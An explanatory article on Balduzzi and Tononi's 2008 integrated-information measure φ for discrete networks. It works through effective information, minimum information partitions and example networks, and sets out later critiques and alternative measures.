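# Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 definition of integrated information (Φ) for discrete dynamical systems

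## What does the 2008 paper measure, and on what kind of system?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s. It holds that consciousness is integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. IIT has had several ways of calculating this quantity. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) gave the definition that became the core of the theory's second version, IIT 2.0. They write the quantity as φ and measure it in bits.

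Balduzzi and Tononi measure how much information a system generates when it enters a particular state through the interactions of its own elements, and how much of that information belongs to the whole system beyond what its parts account for separately. A system generates information, in their sense, when its entering a state narrows down the states it could have come from. This definition needs no receiver, whereas engineers usually think of information as something a sender transmits to a receiver. Balduzzi and Tononi call the amount generated effective information (ei), and they calculate φ by dividing the system into parts and finding how much information is lost.

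### The photodiode and the camera

The project is motivated by facts about the brain which suggest that neither the number of neurons nor the amount of activity is the right thing to measure. The cerebellum has more neurons than the thalamocortical system (the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure beneath it), yet only the thalamocortical system seems essential for consciousness. Thalamocortical neurons are about as active in early sleep, when consciousness fades, as in quiet wakefulness. During a generalized seizure, they fire more intensely and more synchronously, but consciousness lapses.

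Balduzzi and Tononi start from two observations about experience and illustrate each with a thought experiment. In the first, a person and a photodiode (a simple light sensor) face a screen that switches on and off. When the screen goes dark, the photodiode enters one of its two possible states, which amounts to 1 bit of information. The person also registers "dark", but does so by entering one of a vast number of possible states. If the screen showed random frames from every film ever made, each frame would put the person in a different state. The amount of information depends on the number of alternatives, not the richness of the scene, so seeing pure darkness is as informative as seeing a busy street.

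The second thought experiment shows why a large number of possible states is not enough for consciousness. The sensor chip of an idealized megapixel camera has a million binary photodiodes, so it has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or 1,000,000 bits. It too would enter a different state for every film frame, yet few people would call it conscious. The photodiodes do not interact, so the million bits are separate single bits, and the camera would perform exactly as before if someone cut the chip into a million pieces. By contrast, when surgeons sever the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres, the right half of the visual field is experienced independently of the left.

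Both steps rest on an intuition about what lacks experience, and a reader who doubts it has no reason to accept the inference to consciousness. The mathematics does not depend on that intuition. Balduzzi and Tononi also offer φ as a way to describe computing systems in general as integrators of information, not only as processors or stores of it.

### The model

Earlier versions of the measure treated neural systems as stationary Gaussian processes, meaning continuous variables with bell-shaped distributions and statistics that stay constant over time. This allowed exact formulas but ignored time and changing activity. The 2008 definition uses discrete time steps and assigns a value to each state as the system enters it, so the same network can have a high φ at one step and a low φ at the next.

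The systems are networks of elements, which are indivisible units with a finite set of outputs, normally 0 (silent) or 1 (firing). Directed connections determine which elements can affect which others. Each element has a rule, such as AND or XOR, that sets its next output from its current inputs, and the rule may be probabilistic. An element's output at time t depends only on its inputs at time t − 1, so the network is a first-order Markov process. A state is the list of all the elements' outputs at one time step. In the state 110, for example, the first two elements fire and the third is silent.

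The calculation excludes anything inside an element, because an element can affect the rest of the system only through its output. It treats inputs from outside the system as noise and averages over all of them with equal weight.

### Entropy and relative entropy

Two standard quantities from information theory do the work. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution p:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

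A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

With the biased coin as p and the fair coin as q, the relative entropy is 0.19 bits. Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetrical, so swapping the coins gives 0.21 bits. When the reference distribution q is uniform, relative entropy equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of p, which here is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. The calculation of effective information uses this shortcut.

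### Imposing every previous state

To find out what a state reveals about its past, an observer could let the system run and record what precedes what. Balduzzi and Tononi reject this, and their reason is easiest to see in a network of four elements that counts in binary from 0000 to 1111 and starts again. One way to build it is with interacting elements, each computing its next output from its inputs. Another is to give each element its own list of outputs to replay, with no connections at all. The two machines produce the same sequence for ever, and no amount of passive recording, correlation or mutual information will separate them. Interfering with them does. If an experimenter forces the first machine into an arbitrary state, its next state depends on the one imposed, through the connections. In the second, no element responds to any other, and φ is zero. (The replaying elements need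 memory, up to eight steps of it, so the second machine strictly falls outside the model. The point about observation stands regardless.)

Applying the definition therefore means putting the system into every possible state once, usually in a calculation, and noting where each one leads. This gives two distributions over the previous state.

The *a priori repertoire* is the uniform distribution over all possible previous states. A system of n binary elements has 2ⁿ such states, each with probability 1/2ⁿ. The distribution represents complete ignorance of the previous state, before considering the mechanism or the current state.

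The *a posteriori repertoire* is the distribution over previous states given that the system has now entered state x₁. It follows from Bayes' rule. Epasto and Nardelli (2010), in *On a model for integrated information*, wrote out the steps that the original leaves compressed. With a uniform prior, the probability of a previous state x₀ is the chance that x₀ leads to x₁, divided by the sum of that chance over all possible previous states:

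p(x₀ | x₁) = p(x₁ | x₀) / Σ p(x₁ | x₀′)

In a deterministic network this means equal probability for every state that leads to x₁ and zero for the rest.

Effective information is the relative entropy of the a posteriori repertoire with respect to the a priori repertoire. In the notation of the 2008 paper, where p(X₀ → x₁) is the a posteriori repertoire and pᵐᵃˣ(X₀) the a priori one:

ei(X₀ → x₁) = D( p(X₀ → x₁) ‖ pᵐᵃˣ(X₀) ) = n − H( p(X₀ → x₁) )

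The second form holds for n binary elements and implies that ei cannot exceed n bits. For a deterministic network, it reduces to n minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible causes.

### Three AND gates

The standard example has three elements, each an AND gate that receives input from the other two and fires only if both of them fired at the previous step. If the network enters state 001, the third element is firing, so the first and second must both have fired. The first element is silent, so the second and third cannot both have fired, and since the second did, the third did not. The previous state must therefore have been 110. The a posteriori repertoire puts all its probability on that one state out of eight, so its entropy is zero and ei is 3 bits.

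State 000 is less informative because it could follow from any of the four previous states in which fewer than two elements fired. Four equally likely causes have an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 3 bits for all eight possible previous states, so ei is 1 bit.

| State entered | Possible previous states | Entropy of a posteriori repertoire | ei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
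| 001 | 110 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 010 | 101 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 100 | 011 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 111 | 111 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| 011, 101, 110 | none | undefined | undefined |

The last row shows that ei is a property of a transition. The network can never enter state 110 through its own dynamics, so 110 has no repertoire of causes to compare.

Other small systems show what raises or lowers ei. When two elements copy each other's previous output (a "couple"), each state has exactly one possible previous state, but ei is only 2 bits because the couple has only four possible states. Three elements that fire whatever their inputs always end in 111. All eight previous states lead there, so entering 111 rules out none of them and ei is 0. Three elements that fire at random with probability one half also have an ei of 0, because their outputs don't depend on the previous state. Partial noise gives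 intermediate values. If each member of the couple copied correctly only three times in four, each would contribute the 0.19 bits of the biased coin, and ei would be about 0.38 bits.

Effective information (ei) alone does not distinguish a brain from a camera. Two couples with no connection between them have an ei of 4 bits, but only comparing the system with its parts shows that this is just the sum of 2 bits from each couple.

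### Does the uniform prior fit real systems?

Balduzzi and Tononi concede that the definition is hard to apply to biology. An experimenter would have to know the system's causal architecture and decide what its possible states are, including whether two firing patterns that differ by a millisecond count as one state or two. They answer that, in principle, only differences the system itself can detect should count, but this does not tell an experimenter how to find those differences. They also name the restriction to memoryless elements as a shortcoming.

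Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, turned these worries into a more basic objection. Discrete memoryless systems are rare in biology, and the definition has no obvious extension to continuous systems or systems with memory. A continuous variable that can take any real value has no unique maximum-entropy distribution to serve as the a priori repertoire. For a system with memory, it is unclear how to impose a previous state. One could randomize the whole past, set everything but the last step to zero, or randomize one step and let a model fill in the others, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among these.

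Once the AND triple falls silent, it stays silent, but on the 2008 definition it still generates 1 bit at every step, because its gates exclude four of the eight imposed states. Epasto and Nardelli generalized the formula to other priors. If the prior is the distribution the network settles into, a system stuck in one state generates 0 bits, and one that cycles through k states generates log₂ k. Barrett and Seth describe the choice of prior as one between capacity (what a system could do) and process (what it does), and they prefer process, citing William James's view of consciousness. The 2008 definition's uniform prior seems better for describing a mechanism, since a gate's rule covers inputs that never arrive, but it is a poor guide to what the mechanism is doing at the time.

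Their own measure, ΦE, replaces the uniform prior with the observed distribution. It is the mutual information between the past and present of the whole system, minus the sum of the same quantity for each of two parts. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. For Gaussian data, ΦE can be calculated from covariances alone. A second measure, ΦAR, is based on how well a linear regression on the present estimates the past, and it equals ΦE when the data are Gaussian. On most of nine simulated eight-element networks, ΦE was close to a version of the 2008 measure that they had adapted to continuous variables. On one network, ΦE was twice as large (0.250 against 0.125) because the two measures divided the network in different places. Both new measures assume that the statistics stay constant over time, and neither applies to deterministic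 systems, so they cannot be used on the AND gates.

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested six measures of this observational kind on simulated networks and found that no two agreed throughout. They reported that ΦE, which Seth and Barrett had introduced, behaved erratically, "undermining prospects for empirical application". ΦE can also be negative. Suppose two elements always share the same state, and that state reveals 1 bit about the previous one. The whole carries 1 bit about its past, and each element carries the same bit, so ΦE is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) attributes the problem to subtracting redundant information twice and proposes a revised measure, ΦR, that adds the redundancy back. The uniform prior avoids negative values because it makes the elements'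 previous states independent of one another.

The revised measure, ΦR, has done better on brain recordings. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, compared functional MRI recordings from awake and anaesthetized humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. ΦR, averaged over pairs of brain regions, fell under every anaesthetic except one combination in mice. It also accounted for 51% of the variance in macaque arousal that four competing measures jointly explained. The unrevised measure did not change in humans or macaques, rose in anaesthetized mice and marmosets, and was sometimes negative. Luppi and colleagues label it Φ2008, which is confusing because they computed it from observed activity. Its failure is therefore evidence against ΦE and does not test the 2008 definition, which relies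 on perturbation.

Even ΦR can rank less interactive systems higher, as it does at long time lags in the models of *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025). Measures based on observing a brain can also disagree with those based on perturbing it. In *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) recorded electrical activity from the surface of rat brains and computed several observational measures, though not ΦR. These generally rose under the anaesthetics propofol and sevoflurane, contrary to an index of how complex the cortex's response to an electrical pulse is, which is high in wakefulness. One possible explanation they consider is that deeper structures such as the thalamus were driving the recorded regions together. A shared driver can make signals look integrated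 even when the regions producing them barely interact.

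## How is φ calculated?

The two unconnected couples described earlier have an ei of 4 bits when treated as one system. Suppose the first couple can only have reached its current state from 10 and the second only from 01. The system's only possible previous state is then 1001. Treating the couples separately and combining their previous states also gives 1001. The four-element system specifies nothing beyond what the couples specify, so its φ is 0.

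In general, φ compares two probability distributions over the system's previous state. One is the a posteriori repertoire of the whole system. The other is the product of the parts' a posteriori repertoires, each worked out as if the part were a system in its own right. The effective information across a partition P is the relative entropy of the first with respect to the second:

ei(X₀ → x₁ / P) = D( p(X₀ → x₁) ‖ Π p(M₀ᵏ → μ₁ᵏ) )

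Here Mᵏ is the k-th part, μ₁ᵏ is its current state, and the product runs over all m parts.

The effective information depends on how the system is partitioned. If each part contained one element from each couple, all of its inputs would come from outside, so its state would carry no information about its own past, and the effective information across the partition would be 4 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore search for the partition that makes the parts most nearly independent.

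### Noise on the wires

To calculate a part's repertoire, the 2008 definition replaces every input from outside the part with random noise, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Barrett and Seth explain that each connection entering the part has its own noise, so if an outside element connects to two elements inside the part, they receive separately drawn random values rather than a shared one.

Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, writes this rule as a formula. If the part was previously in state m₀, the probability that it is now in state μ₁ is a product over its elements:

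p*(μ₁ | m₀) = Π p(μ₁,ⱼ | m₀)

Each factor is the probability that element j has its current output, averaged over its outside inputs. Dividing p*(μ₁ | m₀) by its sum over all possible m₀ gives the part's a posteriori repertoire.

A shared random value would correlate the two elements, so the part's repertoire would partly reflect their common source. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) gives a similar reason for a product rule in later versions of the theory. Barrett and Seth instead use shared noise because it is simpler, and they report that this does not affect the measure's qualitative behaviour. But shared noise can change the numerical values considerably, as both worked examples below show.

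### Choosing the partition

Comparing partitions by their raw effective information would be unfair. Cutting off a single element usually costs little, because one binary element has only 1 bit of entropy to lose, so most systems would appear to have their weakest link there. Cutting a system into many parts, on the other hand, tends to cost more than cutting it into two. Balduzzi and Tononi correct for both by dividing by

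N = (m − 1) × the maximum entropy of the smallest part

For binary elements, the maximum entropy of a part in bits equals its number of elements, so N for a bipartition is the number of elements in the smaller part.

The search also includes the total partition, in which the whole system is the only part. Balduzzi and Tononi define the effective information across this partition as the ei of the whole system, rather than using the relative entropy formula, which would compare the whole with itself and always give 0. They set N to the whole system's maximum entropy, which is n bits for n binary elements.

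The minimum information partition (MIP) is the partition with the lowest ratio of effective information to N. If several partitions tie, the one with the lowest un-normalized value wins. φ is then the un-normalized effective information across the MIP:

φ(x₁) = ei(X₀ → x₁ / MIP)

Normalization affects the size of φ only by changing where the system is cut. Barrett and Seth explain that φ itself is not normalized because the theory treats it as a physically meaningful quantity. IIT 4.0 still uses some form of normalization, according to *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026).

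The total partition leaves the system whole, but in a system without self-connections its effective information equals that of the split into single elements. Each element on its own receives only noise, so the parts together specify nothing and all the information counts as lost. In such a system, the total partition is always chosen over the split into single elements because it has the larger N (n against n − 1).

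### Four majority gates

In this network, every element receives input from all four elements, including itself, and fires if at least three of them fired at the previous step. If all four are now firing, the previous state was either 1111 or one of the four states with a single silent element. The whole system's repertoire gives each of these five states a probability of 1/5, so the system's ei is 4 − log₂ 5 = 1.68 bits.

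The system can also be divided into two pairs. If both members of a pair fired at the previous step, each fires now if at least one of its two outside inputs is 1, which has probability 3/4. If only one member fired, each needs both outside inputs to be 1, which has probability 1/4. If neither fired, neither can fire now. Because the noise on each wire is independent, the probability that both members fire is the square of these numbers: 9/16 from 11, 1/16 from 10, 1/16 from 01 and 0 from 00. Dividing by their sum, 11/16, gives 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11, which match the weights that Balduzzi and Tononi print (.8, .09 and .09). If both members received the same noise, the weights would be 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

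Multiplying the two pairs' repertoires gives 81/121 for 1111 and 9/121 for each of the four states with one silent element. The remaining 4/121 falls on states that the whole system rules out. The effective information across this partition is therefore

1/5 × log₂[(1/5) / (81/121)] + 4/5 × log₂[(1/5) / (9/121)] = −0.35 + 1.14 = 0.79 bits

This is the φ printed in the 2008 paper. With shared noise it would be 0.42 bits.

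The same method gives the values for every other kind of partition:

| Partition | Effective information across it | N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 0.79 bits | 2 | 0.40 |
| One element and three | 0.66 bits | 1 | 0.66 |
| One pair and two single elements | 0.68 bits | 2 | 0.34 |
| Four single elements | 0.57 bits | 3 | 0.19 |
| Total partition | 1.68 bits | 4 | 0.42 |

Among bipartitions, the split into two pairs has the lowest ratio, even though cutting off one element loses less information in absolute terms. The split into four single elements has an even lower ratio, but Balduzzi and Tononi searched only bipartitions in most of their examples, including this one. Their full definition gives a φ of 0.57 bits here.

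### Three AND gates

The AND triple in state 001 shows the total partition at work. Its only possible previous state is 110, so ei is 3 bits.

One partition separates the first element from the second and third, which form a pair in state 01. The third element is firing, so the second must have fired before, and the third's outside input must have been 1, which has a probability of 1/2. The second element is silent, which is certain if the third was silent before and has a probability of 1/2 if the third was firing. The pair therefore reaches 01 with a probability of 1/2 from 10 and 1/4 from 11, which normalize to a repertoire of 2/3 and 1/3. The first element, on its own, receives only noise, so each of its previous outputs has a probability of 1/2. Together the parts assign 110 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, whereas the whole assigns it 1. The effective information across the partition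 is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

By symmetry, separating the second element from the other two also gives an effective information of 1.58 bits. Separating the third gives log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits. All three bipartitions have N = 1, so their lowest ratio of effective information to N is 1.58. Splitting the system into single elements gives 3 bits with N = 2, a ratio of 1.5. The total partition gives 3 bits with N = 3, a ratio of 1. This is the lowest ratio, so the total partition is the MIP and φ is 3 bits.

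Shared noise would change this result more. The first element would then send the same value to both members of the pair. The third element is firing, so that value must have been 1. Given that value, the second element's silence means that the third had been silent. The pair would therefore specify 10 with certainty, and the effective information across the partition that cuts off the first element would be only 1 bit. This partition's ratio would tie with the total partition's at 1, and the rule for ties would make φ equal to 1 bit instead of 3.

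### Why φ is not a subtraction

φ is a relative entropy, so it can't be negative. Epasto and Nardelli instead write it as the ei of the whole minus the sum of the parts' ei. This formula is not equivalent, because it can give a negative result. For the majority gates, the whole has an ei of 1.68 bits and each pair has an ei of 1.13 bits, so the difference is 1.68 − 2 × 1.13 ≈ −0.59 bits.

Subtracting the pairs' ei from the whole system's ei gives a different result from relative entropy because the pairs' repertoires can be sharp but disagree with the whole's. Each pair's repertoire puts most of its weight on 11, which gives it a high ei, but the whole system's repertoire is spread evenly over five states. Subtraction counts the pairs' ei in full regardless of this mismatch, while relative entropy increases with it.

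The two formulas agree on average under certain conditions. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (*Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, 2015) and Mediano and colleagues write the averaged 2008 measure as the mutual information between the whole system's past and present, minus the sum of the mutual information between each part's past and present. The average holds the partition fixed and weights each current state by how often it follows from a uniformly random previous state.

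One example is a two-element network that Griffith calls OR-GET. The first element fires if either element fired at the previous step, and the second copies the first element's previous state. The network can be divided only one way, into its two individual elements.

| State entered | Probability | ei of the whole | Relative entropy across the bipartition | ei of the whole minus the parts' ei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
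| 00 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 10 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2.58 bits | 1.92 bits |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Average | | 1.5 bits | 1.19 bits | 1.19 bits |

The agreement depends on each part's repertoire being the ordinary conditional distribution of its past given its present. This condition holds in OR-GET because each part is a single element, so no two elements in a part can share an outside source. It fails in the majority network because the noise on each wire is independent. Subtraction then gives −0.59 bits when all the gates are firing and −0.12 bits when all are silent. The network can enter only these two states, so the average is also negative.

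### Can φ exceed the information in the whole system?

Griffith bases an objection on the second row of that table. The whole network has a maximum entropy of 2 bits, but its supposedly irreducible information in state 10 is 2.58 bits. In one state of a related network, OR-XOR, the total ei is 1 bit, but the information across its only bipartition is 1.08 bits. Griffith points out that normalization cannot explain these results, because each network has only one partition.

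That is true only if the total partition is excluded, as Griffith does on the grounds that Tononi's later papers abandoned it. The 2008 definition includes it, so OR-GET has two partitions. The effective information across the total partition is 2 bits, and dividing by N = 2 gives a ratio of 1. This is lower than the bipartition's 2.58, so φ is 2 bits. For the same reason, φ falls to 1 bit in OR-XOR.

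Balduzzi and Tononi state that φ cannot exceed n bits in a system of n binary elements, and the proof takes two lines. The MIP has the lowest ratio of all partitions, including the total partition, and no partition has an N larger than n:

ei(MIP) / N ≤ ei(whole) / n

φ = ei(MIP) ≤ (N / n) × ei(whole) ≤ ei(whole) ≤ n

This also proves the slightly stronger claim that φ can never exceed the ei of the whole system in the same state. Griffith's objection therefore does not apply to the 2008 definition. It applies instead to versions that keep the relative entropy formula but drop the total partition. However, relative entropy across a real division can still exceed all the information there is, and the bound holds only because the search includes the total partition, which leaves the system intact.

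Another of Griffith's examples still holds under the total partition. It has two AND gates that each receive input from both gates, including themselves. When both are firing, each gate's output implies that the same gate was firing before. The two parts together therefore specify 11, as the whole does, and φ is 0. If one gate is replaced with an element that is always silent, φ is 1 bit when the remaining gate fires, so duplicating a computation can lower φ. The example also qualifies Balduzzi and Tononi's statement that φ is zero if and only if the system can be decomposed into independent parts. Epasto and Nardelli proved that disconnected systems have a φ of zero, but here the elements are connected and φ is still zero in one state.

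### Complexes

To find a system's boundaries rather than assume them, Balduzzi and Tononi calculate φ for every subset of elements, treating everything outside the subset as noise. A subset is a complex if its φ is above zero and no larger set containing it has a higher φ. A complex is a main complex if all of its proper subsets have lower φ. Each of the two couples is a complex with a φ of 2 bits, but the four elements together are not a complex.

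Connecting more elements to a complex does not necessarily enlarge it. Suppose three further elements each copy one member of the AND triple. The triple in state 001 still has a φ of 3 bits, and the copies also indicate that its previous state was 110. But the triple's own state already specifies this, so separating the triple from the copies loses no information, and the six-element system has a φ of 0. Balduzzi and Tononi compare the copies to photodiodes taking a snapshot of the triple.

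Each copy and the gate it copies form a two-element complex with a φ of 1 bit. A gate in the triple therefore belongs to two complexes, which the 2008 definition allows. A small complex of high φ can also be inside a larger one of lower φ, and complexes can exchange signals with elements outside them.

Epasto and Nardelli use these terms differently. They call any subset with φ above zero a complex, and they define the φ of a system as the highest φ of any of its subsets. By their definition, the two couples would have a φ of 2 bits, not 0.

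### The cost of the search

The number of partitions grows very quickly with the number of elements. A system of 8 elements has 4,140 partitions, including the total partition, and a system of 12 has about 4.2 million. These counts are for one set of elements in one state, and finding the complexes requires repeating the search for every subset. Griffith puts the limit for exhaustive search at about 32 elements, even on a supercomputer.

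Restricting the search to bipartitions reduces the number of partitions to check to 127 for 8 elements and 2,047 for 12. Balduzzi and Tononi justify this shortcut with a proof that it gives a lower bound on the expected value of φ. For a single state, the result can be too high (0.79 bits instead of 0.57 for the majority gates) or too low (1.58 bits instead of 3 for the AND triple).

Faster methods exist for related measures. Queyranne's algorithm is guaranteed to find the best bipartition when a measure is submodular, which means, roughly, that adding an element to a small set raises the measure by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. A measure based on mutual information is submodular. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) tested whether the algorithm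 also works for two measures that are not submodular, stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information, both calculated from observed activity.

In simulated networks of 14 elements, small enough to check exhaustively, the algorithm found the correct bipartition every time for stochastic interaction and in at least 97% of trials for geometric integrated information. It also found the correct bipartition for both measures on 100 random sets of 14 electrodes recording from a macaque's cortex. Extrapolating from their timings for stochastic interaction, Kitazono and colleagues estimated that the algorithm would take about 197 seconds for a system of 100 elements, compared with 10²⁵ seconds for exhaustive search.

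These results do not apply to the 2008 φ. Kitazono and colleagues searched only bipartitions and did not normalize, and they note that with the 2008 normalization even the mutual information measure is no longer submodular. The algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to find the MIP as Balduzzi and Tononi define it.

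## What values does φ take in the paper's example networks?

Balduzzi and Tononi calculated φ mostly for networks of about a dozen elements or fewer, varying their activity, wiring and rules. They usually searched only bipartitions but used the total partition in some examples, so small differences between φ values may come from the choice of partitions rather than the networks.

### Activity

Balduzzi and Tononi compared four networks whose elements fire if at least two of their inputs are firing. For each number of firing elements, they averaged φ over all the states the network could enter. φ was low when every element was silent, highest at intermediate activity and zero when every element fired. φ peaked at higher activity in more densely connected networks.

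The AND triple has a similar peak. By the full definition, φ is 1 bit in state 000, 3 bits when one gate fires and 1 bit in 111. A silent AND gate provides little information on its own, because three of its four input patterns would have silenced it. But when another gate fires, that firing and the silence together help to identify a single cause.

When every element is firing, the parts may specify the previous state as completely as the whole system does. For example, in a ring of AND gates, each gate takes its two neighbours as inputs. If every gate is firing and a partition cuts the ring into two arcs of at least two gates, each gate has a neighbour in its own arc that could fire only if that gate had fired before. Each arc therefore completely specifies its own previous state, and φ is 0.

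This pattern depends on the rules and wiring. Across bipartitions, the four majority gates have a φ of 0.79 bits when all are firing and 0.43 bits when all are silent. A tree-like network in the 2008 paper also has a higher φ when all its elements fire (1 bit compared with 0.3).

Griffith's pair of AND gates (AND-AND) has a φ of 0 when both gates fire, for the same reason. Its φ averages 0.19 bits over its states. Replacing one gate with an element that never fires (AND-ZERO) raises the average to 0.50 bits, although both networks carry an average of 0.81 bits about their past. Including the total partition, which Griffith leaves out, changes the average φ to 0.31 bits for AND-AND and 0.56 bits for AND-ZERO, so his objection that duplicating a gate can lower φ still applies to the 2008 definition.

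A defender of φ could answer that a duplicate adds nothing to what the system specifies, which is also why elements that copy the AND triple add no integrated information. The result is then consistent, but it is still awkward for a measure of consciousness, because disabling a redundant component could make a system more conscious.

Balduzzi and Tononi also simulated an eight-element network that alternates between low and high activity. If over half the network was recently active, every element falls silent. Otherwise, an element fires with probability 0.15 if it receives fewer than two spikes and always fires if it receives two or more. Over 120 time steps, φ peaked when a few elements were firing and fell almost to zero when activity was very high or had shut down. The shutdown rule depends on activity from more than one time step back, so this network doesn't strictly fit the paper's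 memoryless model.

### Same behaviour, different wiring

In the four-element binary counter, the lowest digit flips at every step, and each higher digit flips only when all the digits below it are 1. Every state has exactly one possible predecessor, so ei is always 4 bits, but φ is either 0.19 or 4 bits, depending on the state.

The difference depends on whether the highest digit has just flipped. Cutting off that digit leaves the other three as a smaller counter whose current state fully specifies its previous state. The highest digit now receives three random inputs. These are all 1 with probability 1/8, so the digit's repertoire assigns a probability of 7/8 to it not having flipped. In 14 of the 16 states, it has not just flipped, and φ is log₂(8/7) = 0.19 bits.

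In the other two states, 1000 and 0000, the highest digit did flip. Cutting it off loses log₂ 8 = 3 bits with N = 1, a ratio of 3. The total partition loses 4 bits with N = 4, a ratio of 1. This is the lowest ratio, so φ is 4 bits. The average φ over a full cycle is 0.67 bits. If φ were the counter's level of consciousness, that level would jump about twentyfold at two steps of every cycle, with no change in the wiring.

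The replay of the same sequence, by contrast, always has a φ of 0. Balduzzi and Tononi also scrambled the counting order, so the network still visited all 16 states but in a less regular sequence. Memoryless elements need denser wiring and more complicated rules to produce this sequence, and φ was 4 bits in every state.

Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, found a similar result with a simplified version of a later measure that considers both causes and effects. They examined three-element networks that cycle through all eight of their states. Each network carries 3 bits of information about its previous state, but they differed in integration, and some had none. They also compared a broader set of reversible networks with the same networks run backwards. In over half of these pairs, the two differed in integration or in the total information specified by their subsets.

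### Architecture

Balduzzi and Tononi searched for a network of eight AND gates with the highest φ in a single state. Each element had two inputs, except two sources, which had none. The network they found had feedback loops, a different set of inputs for each gate, and a φ of 3.75 bits. They conclude that high φ requires both functional specialization (elements with different roles) and functional integration (enough interaction to bind them together).

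The other architectures they studied lack one of these properties or achieve high φ inefficiently:

| Network | State | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized network of 8 AND gates | The state it was optimized for | 3.75 bits |
| 3×3 grid of AND gates | State with the highest φ | 2.3 bits |
| Weakly linked four-element modules | All silent | 1.2 bits per module, 0.7 for the whole |
| Parity network of any size | Any | 1 bit |
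| Feedforward tree | All silent / all firing | 0.3 / 1 bit |
| Tree with a redundant top element | Any | 0 bits |
| n×n grid of XOR gates | Any | n bits |

Connecting several integrated groups does not necessarily produce a more integrated whole. In the modular example, elements interact strongly within each four-element module, but the sparse links between modules limit the integration of the whole network. The whole network is still a complex because no larger set contains it, while the modules are the main complexes.

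In a parity network, every element receives input from all elements, including itself, and fires if an odd number of them fired. The state of the whole network reveals only whether that number was odd or even, which is 1 bit. The state of a part reveals nothing, because random inputs from outside the part make its outputs random too. φ is therefore 1 bit, however many elements the network has. More generally, Balduzzi and Tononi prove that the expected φ is at most 1 bit in any network of binary elements with all-to-all connections where every element follows the same rule and sends identical connections to all the others.

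In a feedforward network, signals never loop back. One example is a tree with a single top element, where the cut between this element and its inputs limits φ however large the tree becomes. Adding a second top element that computes the same function reduces φ to 0, while adding one that computes a different function raises it from 0.3 to 0.5 bits in the silent state. A wider, grid-like feedforward network has no such bottleneck, and its φ grows with size. This result does not hold in later versions of IIT, and Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list feedforward networks among the things that are not conscious.

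Griffith disputes the general conclusion about specialization and integration. In his SHIFT network, four elements form a ring and each copies the one before it, so all four follow the same rule and each has only one input. In another network, 4321, every element receives input from all four, and the elements fire when at least four, three, two and one of them fired, respectively. Griffith calculates an average φ of 2 bits for SHIFT and 1.65 bits for 4321, although 4321 looks both more specialized and more integrated.

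Under the 2008 definition, SHIFT also has a φ of 2 bits. The average φ of 4321 could be at most 2.03 bits, because φ cannot exceed the whole network's ei. Balduzzi and Tononi's conclusion is therefore better read as a description of the networks their search found than as a general law. A ring of simple copying elements can have about as high a φ as a more varied network, because copying preserves all the information about the previous state.

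### What counts as an element

φ also depends on which units the analysis treats as indivisible. Suppose one element receives input from eight others and fires only if all of them fired. Its firing specifies the previous state of all eight, and φ is 8 bits. Adding more inputs would seem to raise φ without limit.

Balduzzi and Tononi then replace the eight-input element with a hierarchy of two-input AND gates. The hierarchy computes the same function but narrows to a bottleneck, and its φ is 1 bit however many inputs it has. It also needs several time steps to do what the eight-input element does in one.

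A similar problem arises when one component copies another and each has 2ⁿ possible outputs. Treating each component as a single element gives a φ of n bits. But if each component consists of n binary elements, connected one-to-one with those in the other, the system is n separate pairs. Each pair has a φ of 1 bit, and the whole system has a φ of 0.

Balduzzi and Tononi conclude that the calculation must start from elementary components and operations, but leave to future work how to test whether a component is elementary. This is a serious gap for any application to the brain, because a neuron has many inputs and a complicated internal structure, and the examples show that treating it as one element or as many could change φ by any amount.

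### Grids and Aaronson's objection

In the XOR grid, φ can grow without limit even though the gates are simple and interact only with their neighbours. The MIP divides the grid down the middle, and the information lost depends on the length of the cut, so φ is n bits for n² gates. Reaching 1,000 bits takes a million gates, which is why Balduzzi and Tononi call the architecture inefficient. They found that φ also grows roughly in proportion to n in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Long-range connections can raise φ further by linking the interiors of the two halves.

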